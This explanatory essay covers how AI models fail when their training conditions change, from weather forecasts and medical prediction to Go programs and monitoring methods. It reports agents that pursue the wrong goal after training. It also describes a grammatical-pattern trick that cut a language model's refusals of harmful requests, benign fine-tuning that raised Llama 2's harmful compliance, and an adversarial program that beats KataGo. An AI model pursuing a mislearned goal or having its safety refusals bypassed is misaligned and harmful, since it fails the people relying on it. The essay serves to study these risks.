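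The size of the AI models' lead depends on which dataset researchers treat as the truth. ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather contained 795,818 heat records for 2022 and an older, widely used dataset contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Against the older dataset, the results were mixed. At 5,778 weather stations the AI models led again, but about half of the records exceeded all their forecasts, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based ensemble. The study covers one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since improved its physics-based system. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out trouble with weather beyond the training data.

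The choice between the two kinds of forecast also depends on which mistakes matter most. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the lead researcher of the study of records, found that the ranking changes with the scoring method. The AI models that give a single forecast mostly miss extremes, while the physics-based model mostly raises false alarms. One common scoring method ignores false alarms, and another can penalise them three times as heavily as misses. If opening cooling centres costs a city €1 million and an unprepared heatwave costs it €10 million, the city should open them whenever the chance of a heatwave exceeds 10 percent. That city would prefer false alarms to misses, but a reliable probability would be more useful to it than a forecast that errs in either direction.

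The gap has narrowed less evenly for storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's model forecast positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. But it still underestimated the strongest winds, and the physics-based ensemble came closer. Google's specialised hurricane model underestimates them less. Cangialosi and colleagues report that its forecasts of storm strength in the Atlantic in 2025, a season with three Category 5 hurricanes, were about as accurate as the official ones. Google says it also trained that model on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which may be why.

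### Lost preconditions

A family that had always eaten fish with its cassava could fall ill when the fish ran out. An AI policy can depend just as heavily on something its makers have not noticed. In 2025, ECMWF's new model began forecasting rain at the same points day after day, even under clear skies. One point was in the English Fens and another in southern Mongolia. According to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, the false rain was often 1 or 2 millimetres a day but could reach 25.

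Pinnington (2026) explains in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* that the model had learned to predict rain from wet soil. Rain wets soil, so the two go together in the training data, and relying on the link probably reduced the model's error. The link did no obvious harm until ECMWF introduced a new version of its physics-based system, which supplies the AI model's starting conditions. The new version described soil moisture differently, and the false rain appeared. ECMWF corrected the soil moisture data and retrained the model with errors in soil moisture counting one hundredth as much. The retrained model was about as accurate as before and no longer produced the spots of rain.

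Forecasters could spot this fault because everyone knows that rain doesn't fall from a clear sky, but a wrong medical prediction can look reasonable. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Rich Caruana and his colleagues explained in 2015 that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

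Suppose that 5 percent of such patients die with intensive care and 15 percent die without it. A model trained on the hospital's records will predict a 5 percent risk because the patients in those records received intensive care, and tests on more records from the same hospital will confirm the figure. If the hospital then sends 1,000 of these patients home without that care because their predicted risk is low, it can expect 100 extra deaths.

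The most accurate model in the project was a neural network. In 86 percent of pairs of one patient who had died and one who had survived, it gave the higher risk to the patient who had died, compared with 77 percent for a simpler statistical model. The researchers still chose the simpler model for use with patients. They could have corrected the network's mistake about asthma, but they feared that it had learned similar patterns that nobody had found. Caruana's team later trained an accurate but readable model on the data and found such patterns for heart disease and chest pain.

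The conditions a model depends on can change suddenly while it is in use. Many American hospitals use software from the company Epic that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched the warnings off because Covid-19 patients had set off so many false ones. Andrew Wong and colleagues found that daily warnings across 24 hospitals rose by 43 percent early in the pandemic while the number of patients fell by 35 percent, so there were 2.2 times as many warnings per patient (1.43 / 0.65). Some of the increase was probably justified, since the remaining patients were sicker.

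### The right behaviour for the wrong goal

When a condition that a human practice depends on no longer holds, the practice usually stops working. An AI agent can also fail by keeping all its skill but using it for the wrong goal. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles expertly, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward in training, so the researchers couldn't tell from the score which one the agent had learned.

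Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In the same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described a case that resembles blind imitation. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It trained alongside an expert that always took the right route, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong route, the agent still followed, although it lost points each time. Its inputs included these penalties, but it had never needed to respond to them in training.

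Language models also learn cues that happen to accompany the right answer. Chantal Shaib and colleagues showed in 2025 that models link grammatical patterns with topics. A model that correctly answered "France" when asked where Paris is could give the same answer to a string of nonsense with the same grammar. These links can also undo safety training. When the researchers put harmful requests into a grammatical pattern typical of harmless training examples, one model's refusal rate fell from 40 to 2.5 percent.

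Also in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds. In unrelated conversations, the model then sometimes answered as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by describing the telegraph as a recent invention. Developers may intend to teach one lesson, but their examples usually fit others too. Adding examples that fit the intended lesson but not the alternative would help, as moving the coin during training would have done, but developers have to think of the alternative first.

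### Unfamiliar opponents

Go programs face opponents that search for weaknesses in how they play, a problem farmers don't have when they cook cassava. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, whose analysis had supported a version of AlphaGo's Move 37. Their program, which human amateurs could beat, won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level.

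The attack leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't defend it until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and in 2023, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program. The attack also worked on other Go programs that had learned by similar methods, so KataGo and AlphaGo could share blind spots.

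In 2024, many of the same researchers tested three defences. One trained KataGo on positions from the attack, another alternated many rounds of attack and retraining, and the last used a different kind of network. The defences made the original attack much less effective, but new attackers found somewhat different approaches and won 91, 81 and 78 percent of their games against the three defences, respectively.

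### Steps that go missing in retraining

Women in Bandundu could shorten the soaking of cassava and still sell it, because the buyers didn't measure cyanide. Developers run a similar risk when they compress a model to make it cheaper to run. Sara Hooker and colleagues found that image-recognition networks could lose most of their weights and keep nearly the same overall accuracy, while their errors increased sharply on unusual images and on groups that were rare in the data. If 1 percent of a hospital's patients belong to one of these groups, and a model's accuracy for them falls from 90 to 60 percent, its overall accuracy drops by 0.3 points, which few hospitals would notice.

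Further training can also remove a trait. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained a version of the language model Llama 2 on ordinary, harmless examples of following instructions. Its rate of compliance with a set of harmful requests rose from 0.3 percent to 16.1 percent. People who customise a model this way want it to do their task better, and they may not think to check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

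Both groups of researchers knew which trait to measure. Traits nobody has thought of can disappear unnoticed, as the lime treatment did when maize crossed the Atlantic. Developers at least keep the old model, so they can run both versions on the same inputs and study every case where the outputs differ.

### Fewer people who can check

In Rogers' model, a population that only copies never finds out that the world has changed. Reliance on AI could lead to the same result if people lose the skill needed to notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres where doctors examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced an AI system that points out growths, and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

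The doctors were experienced, and the change appeared within months. But the researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. The study also measured how well doctors work without AI, which is only part of the skill of catching its mistakes.

Weather services could lose a different kind of check, the comparison of AI forecasts with independent physics-based ones. Most AI forecasts still depend on physics-based systems to estimate the atmosphere's current state, and they learned from records that such systems helped to produce. In that sense they copy what the physics-based systems work out. Pinnington describes an ECMWF project that trains AI to forecast directly from observations, which would reduce this dependence. If weather services then switched off their physics-based systems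 to save money, they would lose the independent forecast. ECMWF says in its *Newsletter No 187* (2026) that it means to combine the two approaches and has no plan to replace physics-based modelling.

### Failing together and recovering quickly

Copies of a model are identical, so an input that makes one fail makes them all fail, whereas villages that process cassava differently don't all fall ill at the same time. Different models can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI weather models tended to fail on the same record-breaking events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data.

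An AI model can also go wrong much faster than a human custom. ECMWF's false rain followed a single change to another system, whereas pellagra took generations to spread through southern Europe. But ECMWF also recovered quickly, while Europeans went on eating untreated maize for centuries. ECMWF (2025) reports an emergency correction to its soil moisture data on 14 May 2025, and the retrained model went into service 11 weeks later, on 31 July.

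Developers can also test a model against a change before it happens, as Sun and colleagues did when they trained a model without strong storms. Hakim and Agrawal (2026) go further in *Gray Swan Factory* by creating storms that never happened. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but they made small changes to the weather before it until their model turned it west, like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm had an even lower central pressure than Sandy.

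Such storms could be used to test AI models or to train them, and the study of weather records recommends adding simulated extremes to the training data. But a simulated storm is only as realistic as the model that produces it. Someone also has to decide which changes to simulate, and before 2020 few hospitals would have tested their sepsis software on a pandemic.

### Warning signs that need no explanation

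People can watch for these failures without understanding a model's reasons. The main methods compare different things, so they miss different failures.

| Method | What it compares | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring results | Recent predictions and what happened | A fall in overall success | Harm to small groups, and outcomes that come late or never |
| Monitoring inputs | Recent inputs and the training data | New kinds of patients, machines or data | The same inputs coming to mean something else |
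| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | One input and the training data | A single strange case | Strange cases that look ordinary to the detector |
| Comparing models | Several models' outputs for one input | Cases on which the models learned different things | Mistakes that they share |

Monitoring results is the most direct method, but it can be slow. Suppose a diagnostic model has been wrong in 5 percent of cases and a change raises this to 7 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise by the usual statistical standard, a hospital needs about

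[(1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.07 × 0.93)) / 0.02]² ≈ 1,030

patients whose true diagnosis it knows. If it confirms ten diagnoses a day, this takes more than three months. Weather services have a great advantage here, because they can check forecasts at thousands of places every day.

Inputs are available immediately, so monitoring them can give an earlier warning. Ali Kore and colleagues showed in 2024 that comparing chest X-rays could detect the arrival of Covid-19 even though a model's usual accuracy scores hardly changed. But some changes in the inputs are harmless, and staff who get too many warnings may start to ignore them. Input monitoring would also be useless in the asthma case. If a hospital stopped sending patients with asthma to intensive care, the same kinds of patients would arrive with the same symptoms, and only their chances of survival would change.

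Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can fail to flag them. One kind of detector uses a network to estimate how probable an input is, given the network's training data, and raises an alarm when the probability is low. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

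The storm experiment also shows a limit of checking a model's inputs against its training data. A simple rule could have raised an alarm whenever a forecast began from a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, the lowest in the reduced training data. But in half of the tests, the forecast began a day before the storm reached that point, so the rule would not have raised an alarm. The forecast still went wrong as soon as the real storm grew stronger than those in the training data. Applying the rule to the model's output would not have raised the alarm in time either, because the forecast pressure fell too slowly. A forecaster would have needed a second forecast from a model trained on stronger storms, or enough knowledge of how hurricanes gain strength to doubt the first.
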